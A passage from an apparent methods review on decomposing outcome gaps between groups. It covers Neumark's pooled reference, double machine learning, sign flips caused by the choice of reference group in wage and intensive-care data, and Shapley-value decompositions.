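4. Repeat for each part, and average the results.

The spread of the individual terms in the formula then gives a standard error. In a variant, Flachaire and Picard randomly split the data in half 100 times, each time fitting the models on one half and applying the formula to the other.

Machine-learning classifiers often produce poorly calibrated propensity scores. Among people given a 70% chance of belonging to K, the share who actually belong may be quite different from 70%, which makes the weights wrong. Flachaire and Picard recommend plotting predicted against actual shares. Quintas-Martinez and colleagues set aside a tenth of their wage data to recalibrate the probabilities.

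### Profiles that one group lacks

The weight a(x) is proportional to e(x) / (1 − e(x)). If the groups are the same size and 99% of the people with a given profile belong to K, each member of H with that profile gets a weight of 99. If everyone with that profile belongs to K, the weight is undefined.

This is not unusual in wage data. Strittmatter and Wunsch, cited by Flachaire and Picard, studied 1.7 million Swiss employees. When they compared workers on the ten covariates that best explained men's wages, 55% of women in the private sector had no comparable man. Adding covariates makes it more plausible to assume that comparable people have similar unobserved characteristics, but also makes comparable people harder to find.

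One response is to extrapolate from H's outcome model, which is risky if the model is flexible. Another is trimming, which drops the members of K whose propensity score exceeds a threshold such as 0.95 or 0.99. Flachaire and Picard show that trimming is also a kind of extrapolation, because it has the same effect on the unexplained part as assuming that the dropped people would have had the same outcomes in H. In their illustration, K's advantage grows with the covariate and H has few members at high values, so trimming removes the people with the largest differences and makes the unexplained part smaller. The result can depend heavily on the threshold, and there is no agreed way to choose one.

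### A family of compromise references

Flachaire and Picard propose changing the reference instead. Let Y(1) be the outcome a person would have in K and Y(0) the outcome the same person would have in H. The 2026 revision of their paper considers all references of the form

w(X) × Y(1) + (1 − w(X)) × Y(0),

where w(X) is a weight between 0 and 1. If people with the same covariates do not differ systematically between the groups in other ways, the mean of this reference at covariates x is w(x) × f_K(x) + (1 − w(x)) × f_H(x). Several older proposals are special cases:

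| Reference | w(x) |
|---|---|
| Group H | 0 |
| Group K | 1 |
| Reimers | ½ |
| Cotton | K's share of all the people in the data, π |
| Neumark | K's share of the people with covariates x, e(x) |

With a reference between the two groups, the unexplained part is how much better K's members do on average than the reference predicts, plus how much worse H's members do. Reimers's version uses the simple average of the two groups' conditional expectations as the reference, as Kitagawa's formulas did.

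David Neumark derived the last version in 1988 from a model of employers' tastes. Using men's pay as the reference means assuming that employers only discriminate against women, and using women's pay means assuming that they only favour men. Neumark allowed for both, and the resulting reference for people with covariates x is their average outcome regardless of group, E[Y | X = x].

To estimate this reference, an analyst can regress the outcome on the covariates in the pooled data, leaving out group membership. Neumark used a linear regression with a few categories of labor. With continuous covariates, a flexible model is useful even if f_H and f_K are both linear, because the mix of the two groups changes with x, which generally makes the pooled relationship non-linear.

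An alternative would be to fit separate models for H and K and combine their predictions using the estimated propensity score. With the true functions, this gives the same reference. With estimated ones, an error in the propensity score also changes the reference itself, and the 2026 revision shows that the resulting estimator is not orthogonal. A pooled outcome model avoids the problem. Write m(x) for the pooled conditional expectation, and let D be 1 for members of K and 0 for members of H. The estimator of the unexplained part is the average over everyone in both groups of

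(1/π + 1/(1 − π)) × (Y − m̂(X)) × (D − ê(X)).

When m̂ and ê are correct, both brackets average zero among people with the same covariates, so a small error in either estimate multiplies a term that averages zero. For the other four references, the estimator with separate models is orthogonal, rather than the one with a pooled model.

The formula for Neumark's reference never divides by the propensity score, so it needs no trimming. To see how it avoids the overlap problem, let d(x) = f_K(x) − f_H(x). The unexplained parts are then averages over the pooled population:

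Reference H: E[ d(X) × e(X) ] / π

Reference K: E[ d(X) × (1 − e(X)) ] / (1 − π)

Neumark: E[ d(X) × e(X) × (1 − e(X)) ] / (π × (1 − π))

If the groups are the same size, a profile equally common in both has a weight of 1 in all three versions. A profile with 99% of its people in K has a weight of 1.98 with H as the reference, although H has hardly any members with that profile from which to estimate f_H. In Neumark's version, its weight is 0.04, and it would be zero if nobody in H had the profile. Suppose again that only K treats burn victims. Neumark's reference for them is K's own death rate, so their treatment cannot contribute to the unexplained part. The method does not estimate how they would have fared at H, because its definition of the unexplained part does not require it.

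### How Neumark's reference shrinks the unexplained part

The weights in the first two formulas average 1, but those in the third usually average less. If d(x) is the same number τ for everyone, the unexplained part is τ with H, K, Reimers's or Cotton's reference. With Neumark's it is

τ × (1 − R²),

where R² is the share of the variance in group membership that the covariates predict. Unless the groups have the same covariates, the reference attributes some of a uniform difference between them to their covariates.

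Flachaire and Picard illustrate this with long hair, which predicts a worker's sex but doesn't affect pay. Suppose there are equal numbers of men (K) and women (H), men earn 30 and women earn 20 whatever their hair, and 20% of men and 80% of women have long hair. The pooled mean is 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 20 = 22 for people with long hair and 28 for people with short hair. Averaging these pooled means over the hair lengths in each group gives 26.8 for men and 23.2 for women. The explained part is therefore 3.6 and the unexplained part 6.4, so hair seems to explain 36% of the pay gap.

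This makes Neumark's reference risky to use with machine learning, which encourages analysts to include every covariate they have. Any covariate that helps to predict group membership raises R². Enough such covariates could identify everyone's group, and the unexplained part would then be zero. The pooled forest of Takács and Vincze estimates the same reference, and its covariates include industry, which often differs between men and women.

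Covariates that predict group membership and are also relevant to pay create a subtler difficulty. If an occupation employs only women, its reference is those women's own pay. If their wages are low because the occupation is female, the decomposition counts that effect as explained.

In 2008, Fortin and Jann proposed adding a group indicator to the pooled regression and ignoring its coefficient when computing the reference. Fairlie's pooled logit model does the same. In the example, the indicator accounts for the whole difference of 10, and hair correctly gets a coefficient of zero. Flachaire and Picard argue that adding the indicator changes what Neumark's method estimates rather than correcting the estimate, because in the linear case the result is on average close to Cotton's. Adding it restores a sensible treatment of irrelevant covariates but removes the protection against limited overlap.

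One can also divide Neumark's unexplained part by 1 − R², which gives 6.4/0.64 = 10 in the example. When d(x) varies, the result is an average of d(x) that gives most weight to profiles well represented in both groups. Flachaire and Picard show that this result equals the slope from regressing Y − m(X) on D − e(X), a standard estimate in the treatment-effects literature. It describes only the people who have counterparts in the other group.

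Neumark's reference does not always give a smaller figure when d(x) varies. One of their counterexamples has two equally large groups and three profiles:

| Profile | Share of all people | Share who belong to K | d(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20% | 20% | −1 |
| Second | 20% | 80% | −1 |
| Third | 60% | 50% | +1 |

The unexplained part is 0.2 with either group as the reference and 0.344 with Neumark's reference. Neumark's reference gives less weight to the two lopsided profiles, where K does worse. A compromise between the two groups' references therefore may not give an unexplained part that lies between the two standard answers.

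### Two wage gaps

In the 2025 version of their paper, Flachaire and Picard apply these estimators to two datasets. The first covers 712 employed Hispanic workers in the Chicago area, with natives as K and foreign-born workers as H. The gap in mean log wages is 0.143, and the covariates are age, sex and education. The second covers 29,217 workers in the United States in 2012, with men as K and women as H. The gap is 0.261, and the covariates include marital status, education and experience. The table gives the unexplained parts, with standard errors in brackets. Both machine-learning columns use boosted trees.

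| Data and reference | Linear regression | Plug-in | Double machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago, foreign-born (H) | 0.066 | 0.138 | 0.119 (0.069) |
| Chicago, natives (K) | 0.122 | 0.184 | 0.134 (0.070) |
| Chicago, Neumark | 0.075 | 0.114 | 0.108 (0.046) |
| United States, women (H) | 0.288 | 0.288 | 0.288 (0.010) |
| United States, men (K) | 0.271 | 0.272 | 0.269 (0.010) |
| United States, Neumark | 0.272 | 0.272 | 0.271 (0.010) |

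In the Chicago data, the correction matters most when natives are the reference group. The plug-in estimate of the unexplained part, 0.184, is larger than the whole gap, which would mean that foreign-born workers had more valuable characteristics than natives. The corrected estimate is slightly smaller than the gap. Reweighting alone was very unstable, giving −0.079 with one group as the reference and 0.450 with the other. Dividing the weights by their sum changed these estimates to 0.130 and 0.134.

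Flachaire and Picard conclude that the linear regressions may be misspecified and that much more of the Chicago gap is unexplained than those regressions suggest, but the sample is too small to establish this. With foreign-born workers as the reference group, a 95% confidence interval around the machine-learning estimate runs from about −0.02 to 0.26, which includes both zero and the linear estimate of 0.066.

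Neumark's reference gives the smallest standard error, partly because shrinking an estimate also shrinks its standard error. But the estimate is also 2.4 standard errors from zero, compared with 1.7 and 1.9 for the other two, so giving less weight to poorly matched workers seems to have made it more precise.

In the larger dataset, the choice of method makes almost no difference. Twelve of the thirteen explanatory variables are categorical, and Flachaire and Picard suggest that interactions between them matter little. The unexplained part exceeds the gap in every row, so women's recorded characteristics are slightly more favourable than men's. Switching the reference group between men and women changes the estimate by about 0.02, far more than switching between linear regression and machine learning does. In other data, changing the reference group can reverse the conclusion, and Quintero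 and colleagues (2026) warn that machine learning and large samples do not automatically prevent this.

### Counterfactual means with only some covariates switched

Other recent work has extended double machine learning. According to Koh, a 2025 study by Mao and colleagues deals with counterfactual means and aggregate effects, which is the two-part problem. Quintas-Martinez and colleagues also estimate the intermediate means, in which only some covariates have switched from one group to the other.

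Suppose education, x1, affects occupation, x2, and both affect wages. One intermediate mean combines H's distribution of education, K's distribution of occupation at each level of education, and H's wages for given education and occupation. The analyst builds it from two nested regressions:

1. Among H's members, regress wages on education and occupation, which gives g2(x1, x2).
2. Among K's members, regress the predictions from g2 on education alone, which gives g1(x1).
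3. Average g1 over H's members.

Each regression needs its own correction, so the full formula is

E_H[g1(X1)] + E_K[ a1(X1) × (g2(X1, X2) − g1(X1)) ] + E_H[ a2(X1, X2) × (Y − g2(X1, X2)) ].

The weights a1 make K's education match H's, and the weights a2 make H's occupations match K's at each level of education. The estimate is right if, at each stage, either the regression or the weights are right, a property Quintas-Martinez and colleagues call multiple robustness. They prove that the estimator is consistent and approximately normal in large samples, which makes confidence intervals possible.

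On simulated data, when one of the two models lacked necessary squared terms, the estimator performed as well as whichever simple method, regression or reweighting, was still correctly specified. When both models lacked them, its error was significantly larger. With neural networks or boosting, it was generally at least as accurate as the better of the two simple methods.

Their application uses a 2015 survey of 18,137 men and 14,382 women in the United States. With women as K and men as H, the gap in hourly wages is −$7.91, or 24% of men's mean wage. They averaged each contribution over all the orders of switching. Education narrows the gap because women in the sample are slightly more educated. Differences in occupation between men and women with the same education widen it by slightly more, so the two effects nearly cancel. Most of the gap comes from differences in pay between men and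 women with the same education and occupation. For example, female managers with a college degree earn $13.77 an hour less than male managers with one. The data do not record work experience, so these pay differences include its effect.

### Assumptions for a causal reading

Double machine learning improves the estimate of a counterfactual mean, but interpreting that mean causally requires further assumptions. Quintas-Martinez and colleagues assume that the analyst knows an order in which the covariates affect one another and that the same causal graph applies to both groups. They also assume that group membership does not affect any unobserved factor that affects both the covariates and the outcome. In the wage example, this last assumption could be violated if employers treated boys' and girls' job preferences differently during school and this shaped both occupation and later pay.

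Flachaire and Picard are more cautious, calling the analogy between the unexplained part and a treatment effect "purely notional" for groups such as men and women. No experiment could assign people to these groups. Education and occupation are also determined after sex, whereas the control variables in a treatment study should be determined before the treatment.

Another approach is to estimate the effect of changing a covariate. *Decomposition analysis to identify intervention targets for reducing disparities* (2017) interprets a decomposition causally, as the effect of intervening on explanatory variables. *Nonparametric Causal Decomposition of Group Disparities* (2023) develops multiply robust estimators for such effects and applies them to the role of college graduation in the income gap between people from richer and poorer families.

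Jackson, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Estimation Strategies for Causal Decomposition Analysis with Allowability Specifications*, spell out the assumptions using the example of uncontrolled high blood pressure. It is more common in a historically disadvantaged group, K, than in an advantaged group, H. The question is how much the gap would shrink if doctors intensified treatment for K's patients, for example by raising a dose, as often as they do for comparable patients in H. The analyst has to decide which differences are fair. Jackson and colleagues would compare outcomes among patients of the same age and sex, and would let treatment depend on initial blood pressure but not on neighborhood disadvantage. The causal reading then requires that:

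- both groups include patients of every age and sex in the population used for the comparison;
- taking part in a study would not change how patients' outcomes depend on their treatment and characteristics;
- for every initial blood pressure found among K's patients of a given age and sex, H has similar patients;
- among K's patients with the same recorded characteristics, including neighborhood disadvantage, those who get more intensive treatment would not have fared differently from the others under the same treatment;
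- K's patients with each set of characteristics already receive, in some cases, each treatment that the intervention might assign;
- a treatment has the same effect whether the intervention assigns it or a doctor chooses it in the usual way.

An ordinary detailed decomposition is unlikely to meet these conditions for all its covariates at once. Jackson and colleagues point out that it gives the treatment and the other covariates equal status. The analyst does not choose the other covariates to remove confounding between treatment and outcome, and may include some that are consequences of the treatment. Using a flexible model does not fix this choice of covariates. It also cannot show whether patients with the same records would have fared equally well under the same treatment, because we observe each patient's outcome under only one treatment.

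## How the choice of reference group can reverse the conclusion

The explained or unexplained part of a gap can be positive with one reference group and negative with the other, so two analysts could draw opposite conclusions from the same fitted models. Quintero and colleagues (2026) call this a sign flip and examine how it arises and how often.

### Two lines that cross

One of their examples concerns two invented groups of adults whose doctors are monitoring them for high blood pressure. Group H lives in a well-resourced area with frequent check-ups. Group K has longer journeys to clinics and less access to healthy food. The outcome is systolic blood pressure, in millimetres of mercury (mmHg), and the only covariate is body mass index (BMI), a measure of weight relative to height. In both groups, mean blood pressure rises with BMI in a straight line:

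| Group | Mean BMI | Intercept | Slope | Mean blood pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | 25 | 110.4 | 1.0 | 135.4 |
| K | 27 | 100.0 | 1.4 | 137.8 |

The gap, K's mean minus H's, is 2.4. If K's members were on H's line, their mean would be 110.4 + 27 = 137.4. If H's members were on K's line, theirs would be 100 + 1.4 × 25 = 135. The two decompositions are therefore:

| Reference group | Counterfactual mean | Explained part | Unexplained part |
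|---|---|---|---|
| H | 137.4 | +2.0 | +0.4 |
| K | 135.0 | +2.8 | −0.4 |

Quintero and colleagues subtract K's mean from H's, so every sign in their table is reversed. They report an unexplained part of −0.4 with H as the reference and +0.4 with K as the reference.

With H as the reference, K's blood pressure is higher than its members' BMI would predict, and an analyst might attribute the excess to worse care. With K as the reference, H has the unexplained disadvantage instead. The example specifies both lines exactly, so the reversal can't be due to sampling error or a wrong model.

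Both results are correct, because they concern different people. The lines cross at a BMI of 26. Above that point, people with the same BMI have higher blood pressure in K, and below it they have higher blood pressure in H. With H as the reference, the decomposition measures the distance between the lines at K's mean BMI of 27, and with K as the reference, it measures the distance at H's mean of 25. In both cases, the group's mean blood pressure would be 0.4 lower on the other group's line.

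### The conditions for a flip

The amount that moves between the two parts when the reference group changes is Kitagawa's interaction, summed over the covariates:

I = Σ (b_Kj − b_Hj) × (m_Kj − m_Hj)

Switching the reference from H to K adds I to the explained part and subtracts it from the unexplained part. The explained part therefore changes sign if I has the opposite sign to its value under H and is larger in size. The unexplained part changes sign if I has the same sign as its value under H and is larger in size. In the blood-pressure example, I is 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, so the explained part grows from 2.0 to 2.8 and the unexplained part changes from 0.4 to −0.4.

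Quintero and colleagues give an equivalent condition for the unexplained part in terms of intercepts. It flips if and only if a_H − a_K lies strictly between

Σ (b_Kj − b_Hj) × m_Hj and Σ (b_Kj − b_Hj) × m_Kj.

In the example, the difference in intercepts is 10.4, which falls in the narrow window between the two limits, 10.0 and 10.8. Quintero and colleagues chose the intercepts so that the lines would cross near the middle of the BMI range. The window widens as the groups' slopes or covariate means differ more.

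With a single covariate, the explained part flips sign only if the slopes have opposite signs in the two groups, for instance if a higher BMI raised blood pressure in one group and lowered it in the other. With several covariates, it can flip even if each slope has the same sign in both groups. Suppose K's members average one more year of schooling than H's and one year less of work experience. In H, a year of schooling adds 2 to pay and a year of experience adds 1, so with H's slopes the explained part is 2 − 1 = +1. In K, schooling adds 1 and experience adds 2, so with K's slopes it is 1 − 2 = −1. Quintero and colleagues write of their hospital data that some slopes must change sign for the explained part to flip, but this isn't true with several covariates. An analyst therefore can't rule out a flip by checking that every slope has the expected sign.

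For non-linear models, let d(x) = f_K(x) − f_H(x). The unexplained part is the average of d over K's members when H is the reference, and over H's members when K is. Its sign flips if these two averages have opposite signs, which can happen only if each group has the higher predicted outcome at some values of x.

Flips need not be small. In a case adapted from the paper, the covariate averages 0 in H and 200 in K, its slope is −0.045 in H and +0.055 in K, and K's intercept is 10 lower than H's. The gap is only 1. With H as the reference, the explained part is −9 and the unexplained part +10. With K as the reference, they are +11 and −10. (The printed version omits the difference in intercepts, without which its figures do not follow.)

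### Deaths in intensive care

To look for flips in real data, Quintero and colleagues compared the in-hospital death rates of men and women in the records of 3,429 intensive-care patients. The covariates were age, type of intensive-care unit, and heart rate, blood pressure, temperature and urine output at admission. They formed 139 overlapping subsets of the data, including quarters of the patients by heart rate, tenths by age, patients with a fever, and 100 random samples.

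In each subset they fitted separate models for men and women and decomposed the gap with each sex as the reference. They did this with five kinds of model: linear regression, logistic regression, a small neural network, a boosted-tree program called XGBoost, and TabPFN, a large neural network trained in advance to make predictions from tables of data. The table shows how many subsets had a flip in at least one of the two parts. It omits logistic regression, which had about as few flips as linear regression.

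| Model | Subsets with a flip (of 139) | Significant at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 27 | 2 |
| XGBoost | 62 | 10 |
| Neural network | 62 | 17 |
| TabPFN | 76 | 19 |

The last column counts a flip as significant if the two estimates have opposite signs and at least one of them differs significantly from zero. This definition is weak because the other estimate may be indistinguishable from zero, in which case its true value could have the same sign as the first. The column may therefore include subsets where the data do not establish a reversal.

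For linear regression, the random samples don't support Quintero and colleagues' view that the flips are inherent to the decomposition in this dataset. In the whole cohort, the death rate differs between the sexes by only 0.79 percentage points, and neither part changes sign when the reference group changes. The unexplained part is −0.35 points with one reference and −0.77 with the other. A random sample differs from the cohort only by chance, so a flip in one of these samples is due to sampling error, which is unsurprising when the true values are so close to zero.

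The flexible models produced many more flips, and Quintero and colleagues suggest that richer models may make the problem worse. They may do so by representing real differences between men and women that a straight line misses. But the samples are small for such models. A 30% sample has about 1,030 patients, of whom roughly 145 died if the death rate was typical, and the neural network has over 700 adjustable weights to fit separately for each sex. Quintero and colleagues also averaged the models' predictions directly, without the correction that double machine learning makes for regularisation. The resulting bias could change an estimate's sign, and the bootstrap standard errors, which come from refitting the models to resampled patients, would not reveal it.

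### Patients with a moderately raised heart rate

The paper's main illustration is the subset of 816 patients whose heart rate at admission was between the median and the 75th percentile. Take women as H and men as K. Men's death rate was 3.5 percentage points higher, with a standard error of 2.3. Linear regression splits this gap as follows, in percentage points with standard errors in brackets:

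| Reference group | Explained part | Unexplained part |
|---|---|---|
| Women (H) | +2.1 (0.7) | +1.4 (2.5) |
| Men (K) | −0.7 (1.1) | +4.2 (2.5) |

With women as the reference, men's condition at admission explains more than half of the gap between men's higher death rate and women's. A doctor might then investigate what happens to men before they reach intensive care. With men as the reference, their condition at admission slightly favours them, so the unexplained part is slightly larger than the whole gap. The doctor might look at men's treatment instead.

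This happened because the fitted slopes for several covariates have opposite signs, with higher values going with more deaths among women and fewer among men. The difference between men's and women's means has the same sign for all of these covariates, so their contributions add up instead of cancelling. In the regression on heart rate alone, with the other covariates held at their means, the two lines slope in opposite directions.

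It would be odd for so many risk factors to work in opposite directions for men and women, and Quintero and colleagues call the flip surprising. Chance is a plausible explanation. The subset contains only a quarter of the patients and a narrow range of heart rates, which makes the slope on heart rate hard to estimate. The negative explained part is well within one standard error of zero, and the total gap is not statistically significant. Neither XGBoost nor TabPFN shows a flip in this subset. The researchers also picked this subset after searching through 139. The example shows that an analyst can get opposite signs from a reasonable-looking dataset, but it is weak evidence that the true values have opposite signs.

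The study also seems to have swapped the labels for men and women. Before dropping incomplete records, it counts 2,246 women (56%) and 1,751 men. The data come from a 2012 prediction contest. Silva, Moody and colleagues report in *Predicting In-Hospital Mortality of ICU Patients* that 43.8% of the contest's 12,000 patients were women and 56.1% were men. They divided these patients at random into three sets of 4,000, so the only set whose outcomes they released should have nearly the same proportions. PhysioNet, the archive that hosts the data, codes women as 0 and men as 1, and reversing this code would produce the pattern in the study. Swapping the labels does not affect whether a part flips, but it would mean that women, not men, had the higher death rate in the heart-rate subset.

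### Earnings in census data

The second search used United States census data on income and health insurance. For earnings, linear regression produced flips in 35 of 217 comparisons and boosted trees in 29, so a more flexible model does not always produce more flips. This may differ from the hospital study because census surveys are far larger, which leaves flexible models less noise to fit.

The first version of the paper, dated April 2026, reported a different census search, which used linear regression on 871,849 full-time workers from the 2016 American Community Survey. Among 355 comparisons, the explained part never flipped and the unexplained part flipped once. Flips occurred in 0.3% of comparisons in this search and 16% in the other, although both used the same kind of model. Neither figure can serve as a general rate, because the rate evidently depends a lot on how the analyst sets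 up the comparisons.

Published studies provide little evidence about how often the conclusion reverses. Quintero and colleagues looked at a selection of papers that use the decomposition and found that many report results for only one reference group. Four papers reported results for both, and the sign did not change in any of them. The selection was not meant to be representative, and researchers may be less inclined to publish a result whose sign depends on the reference group.

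### Half of the parameter space

Quintero and colleagues also calculated how common flips would be if every possible set of regression coefficients were equally likely. In their proof, they shift and rescale each covariate so that its mean is 0 in one group and 1 in the other, which is possible whenever the two means differ. If H is the group with means of 0, the explained part is the sum of the reference group's slopes. They assume that all slopes and intercepts vary independently and uniformly between −M and M, where M is any positive number.

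Each group's sum of slopes is now equally likely to be positive or negative, whatever the other group's sum is. The two sums therefore have opposite signs in exactly half of the parameter space, and there the explained part changes sign with the choice of reference group. This holds for any M and any number of covariates.

The unexplained part also depends on the intercepts. With K as the reference, it equals the difference in intercepts. With H as the reference, it equals that difference plus the sum of the differences in slopes. It therefore changes sign if the sum of the slope differences has the opposite sign to the intercept difference and is larger in magnitude. With one covariate, each of these conditions holds half the time, so the unexplained part changes sign in a quarter of the space. The share is about 40% with ten covariates and approaches a half as their number grows, because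 the sum of many slope differences is usually larger in magnitude than the single intercept difference. Simulations in which the covariate means also varied at random gave similar results.

With many covariates, at least one part would flip in three quarters of the parameter space. In the linear regressions, this happened in 19% of the hospital subsets and far less often in the first census search. Quintero and colleagues explain that flips were rarer there because real coefficients are not spread evenly over the parameter space. For example, a higher BMI probably raises blood pressure in both groups.

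For the explained part, the uniform distribution itself is harmless. Any continuous distribution that is symmetric around zero gives the same answer of a half, as long as the two groups' slopes are independent. Independence matters much more. *Number of Sign Changes* (2019) includes a formula that can replace it. If two normally distributed quantities have means of zero and a correlation of ρ, they have opposite signs with probability arccos(ρ)/π. Applying this to the two sums of slopes gives:

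| Correlation between the groups' sums of slopes | Explained part flips |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% |
| 0.5 | 33.3% |
| 0.8 | 20.5% |
| 0.9 | 14.4% |
| 0.99 | 4.5% |

Even with a correlation of 0.99, we would expect 16 flips of the explained part in 355 comparisons, but the first census search found none. The assumption that the sums are centred on zero must also be wrong. If the two sums were independent but averaged two standard deviations above zero, they would have opposite signs in 4.4% of cases. At three standard deviations, the figure would be 0.3%, or about one comparison in 355.

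A sum of slopes is far from zero when the differences between the groups mostly work in the same direction, as when one group has more schooling, more experience and better-paid occupations. If one group has more schooling and the other more experience, the effects of these differences partly cancel, and the sum can be close to zero even though every covariate has a strong and predictable effect. The explained part should change sign more often in comparisons like this.

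Correlation between the two groups' coefficients does less to prevent flips of the unexplained part, because this part depends only on the differences between those coefficients. With ten covariates and normally distributed coefficients of equal variance, the share of flips falls from 40% to 25% if the slopes have a correlation of 0.9 between the groups and the intercepts remain independent. But if the intercepts are equally correlated, the differences in slopes and in intercepts shrink by the same factor, and the share returns to 40%. So even groups with very similar coefficients can have regression lines that cross between their means.

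Quintero and colleagues explain separately that the unexplained part cannot change sign if the group with the higher intercept also gets more from the covariates at both groups' means. In wage data, for example, the group with higher starting pay would also have a higher return to experience. This condition held in 230 of the 355 comparisons in the first census search and in none of the 139 hospital subsets.

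A weakness of this condition is that it depends on where the analyst sets each covariate's zero. In the schooling example from the first section, K has the lower intercept (4 against 10) and the higher return, so the condition fails. If the analyst counts schooling from the tenth year, K has the higher intercept (34 against 30) as well as the higher return, so the condition holds. In both versions, the unexplained part is positive with either reference group, because the lines cross at 6 years, well below both groups' mean schooling. The share of comparisons that meet the condition therefore depends partly on how the analyst coded the data.

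They also suggest that omitted covariates could make flips of the unexplained part rarer. For example, if a hospital's records lack a measure of chronic illness, some of the effect of illness goes into the intercepts and some into the slopes of related covariates. If illness is related to the recorded covariates differently in the two groups, both the intercepts and the slopes will differ more between the groups. But a flip depends on the relative size of these two differences, so omitting a covariate makes flips less likely only if it increases the difference in intercepts more than the difference in slopes, or gives both differences the same sign.

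### Reporting both references

Quintero and colleagues recommend that analysts always report results for both reference groups. This requires no new data or models, since the analyst has already fitted one model per group, and it would reveal every reversal. If a study reports results for only one reference group, readers can't tell whether the other would have given the opposite answer.

The blood-pressure example suggests that the two references answer different policy questions, because each result concerns a different set of patients, although Quintero and colleagues doubt that the questions are clearly distinguishable in their hospital example. If K's clinics are considering H's methods, they need to know how their own patients would fare. The calculation with H as the reference addresses this, provided that the difference between the lines reflects care. *Average Gaps and Oaxaca–Blinder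 Decompositions*, a paper on racial gaps in test scores and wages, similarly distinguishes the average loss of the disadvantaged group from the average gain of the advantaged one. It shows that a regression estimate of the gap is close to the average loss when the disadvantaged group is small and close to the average gain when that group is the majority. An analyst who reports a single regression estimate may therefore have chosen between the two questions without realising it.

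An analyst with a specific question can use the reference that fits it for the main result and the other as a check. Combining the two results into one number would hide the disagreement. In the blood-pressure example, averaging the references gives an unexplained part of zero, which wrongly suggests that the lines are the same. A compromise reference such as Neumark's needs its own justification.

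Reporting the two sets of estimates without confidence intervals can also make a disagreement between them look more certain than it is. In the heart-rate subset, the explained part falls by 2.8 points when the reference changes from women to men. A confidence interval for that change would show whether the two estimates really differ, and an interval for each estimate would show whether its sign is reliable. With a flexible model, the analyst should correct the estimates for regularisation before interpreting a reversal.

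If the conclusion still reverses after these checks, the most useful thing to report is where the difference between the groups' conditional expectations changes sign, which is at a BMI of 26 in the blood-pressure example. A health department could then look for what K's clinics do better for patients below that BMI and what H's clinics do better for patients above it.

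## Sharing the gap among covariates with Shapley and Owen values

An analyst with no reason to prefer one reference group, or one order of switching covariates, can average the results from every choice. Game theorists call this average the Shapley value. In November 2026, Koh combined it with a refinement, the Owen value, in a decomposition that treats the two groups alike and works with any prediction model.

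### The Shapley value

Lloyd Shapley proposed the value in 1953 for games in which players earn a payoff together and have to divide it. Write v(S) for the payoff that a set of players S would earn without the others. Suppose the players join one at a time, and each receives the amount by which the payoff rises when they join. That amount depends on who has already joined, so a player's Shapley value is the average over every possible order of joining. For player j among n players, it is

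Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with j) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over all sets S that do not include j, and |S| is the number of players in S. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which the members of S join before j and everyone else joins after j.

To divide the explained part of a gap, let the players be the covariates, and let joining mean switching from H's values to K's. In the earlier example where earnings are hours times hourly pay, mean earnings rise by 1 if only hours switch, by 2 if only pay switches, and by 5 if both do. The Shapley values are therefore:

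Hours = ½ × 1 + ½ × (5 − 2) = 2

Pay = ½ × 2 + ½ × (5 − 1) = 3

The Shapley value is the only rule with all of these properties:

- The amounts add up to the total payoff.
- Two players who make the same difference to every set of other players receive the same amount.
- A player who never makes a difference receives nothing.
- If a payoff is the sum of two others, each player receives the sum of what they would receive from each.

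In the earnings example, these properties lead to a single answer. The payoff is the sum of three simpler payoffs: 1 once hours switch, 2 once pay switches, and another 2 once both have switched. Pay doesn't affect the first, so hours receive all of it. Likewise, hours don't affect the second, so pay receives all of it. Hours and pay are equally necessary for the third, so each receives 1. Adding these amounts gives 2 for hours and 3 for pay.

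By the same argument, the Shapley value divides any interaction equally among the covariates involved. With ten covariates, Rothe's decomposition can have 1,013 interactions, which the Shapley value reduces to one figure per covariate. The equal division follows from the decision to treat covariates alike, not from evidence in the data that half of an interaction belongs to hours.

### From inequality to gaps between groups

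Economists first used the Shapley value in this way to study inequality. Shorrocks (2013), in *Decomposition procedures for distributional analysis*, presented a general framework that had circulated since 1999. Chantreuil and Trannoy (2011), in *Inequality decomposition values*, used Shapley and Owen values to divide an index of income inequality among sources of income. *Shapley-Value Decompositions of Changes in Wage Distributions* applies the Shapley value to changes in wages over time, so that the contributions of workers' recorded characteristics, the returns to those characteristics, and unrecorded characteristics do not depend on the order in which they are considered.

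Audoly, McGee and colleagues (2025), in *A Practitioner’s Note on the Shapley-Owen-Shorrocks Decomposition*, consider the approach underused and explain how to apply it. One of their examples is the function

β0 + β1 x1 + β2 x2 + β3 x2 x3.

Here x3 has no effect unless x2 is present, but it still receives ½ β3 x2 x3, half of the interaction. No covariate receives the constant β0, because the contributions measure the distance from a starting point where all covariates are absent. In a comparison of two groups, the starting point is one group's mean.

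Two of the applications that Audoly and colleagues list concern gaps between groups. One is a study of racial differences in wealth, and the other is a study of the gap in post-secondary education between people with and without an early disability. Audoly and colleagues warn against reading contributions as percentages of the total when some are negative. The number of calculations doubles with each added covariate, so they suggest grouping covariates where that makes sense.

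### Predictions, errors and unfair classifiers

In machine learning, the best-known use of the Shapley value is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee published in 2017. It explains the output of a single fitted model, usually its prediction for one person. Suppose, as before, that K's members work 2 hours on average at an average hourly pay of 3, and that hours and pay are independent. One member works 4 hours at a pay of 5 and so earns 20, 14 more than K's mean. Entering only this member's hours raises the prediction by 6, entering only their pay raises it by 4, and entering both raises it by 14. SHAP therefore assigns 8 to hours and 6 to pay.

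These figures involve only one group. If the analyst repeats the calculation for every member of K and averages the results, each covariate's contribution is zero, because SHAP measures each member against K's own mean. Quintero and colleagues therefore argue that SHAP and similar methods do not answer the health department's question about two hospitals.

An analyst can adapt SHAP to compare groups by explaining f_H's predictions for K's members and taking the values of any missing covariates from members of H. The SHAP values, averaged over K, then add up to the explained part with H as the reference group. This combines every member of K with every member of H, which causes a problem when covariates are related.

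Other researchers have used Shapley values to explain why a model predicts less accurately in one population than in another. Zhang and colleagues (2023), according to Koh, divide the difference in accuracy among changes in the processes that generate the data. Singh and colleagues (2024) divide it first among types of change and then among covariates. A model's average error is a mean, so the two-part identity applies to it, with each person's error as the outcome. But explaining a gap in error is different from explaining a gap in the original outcome, because a model can be equally accurate at two hospitals even though far more patients die at one of them.

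Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard (2026), in *Shapley meets Rawls*, explain why a classifier treats groups unequally. They trained one to predict from census records whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Among people who do earn that much, the classifier identified a larger share of men than of women, by about 24 percentage points. They divided this gap among four covariates with several rules, two of which give the following contributions in percentage points:

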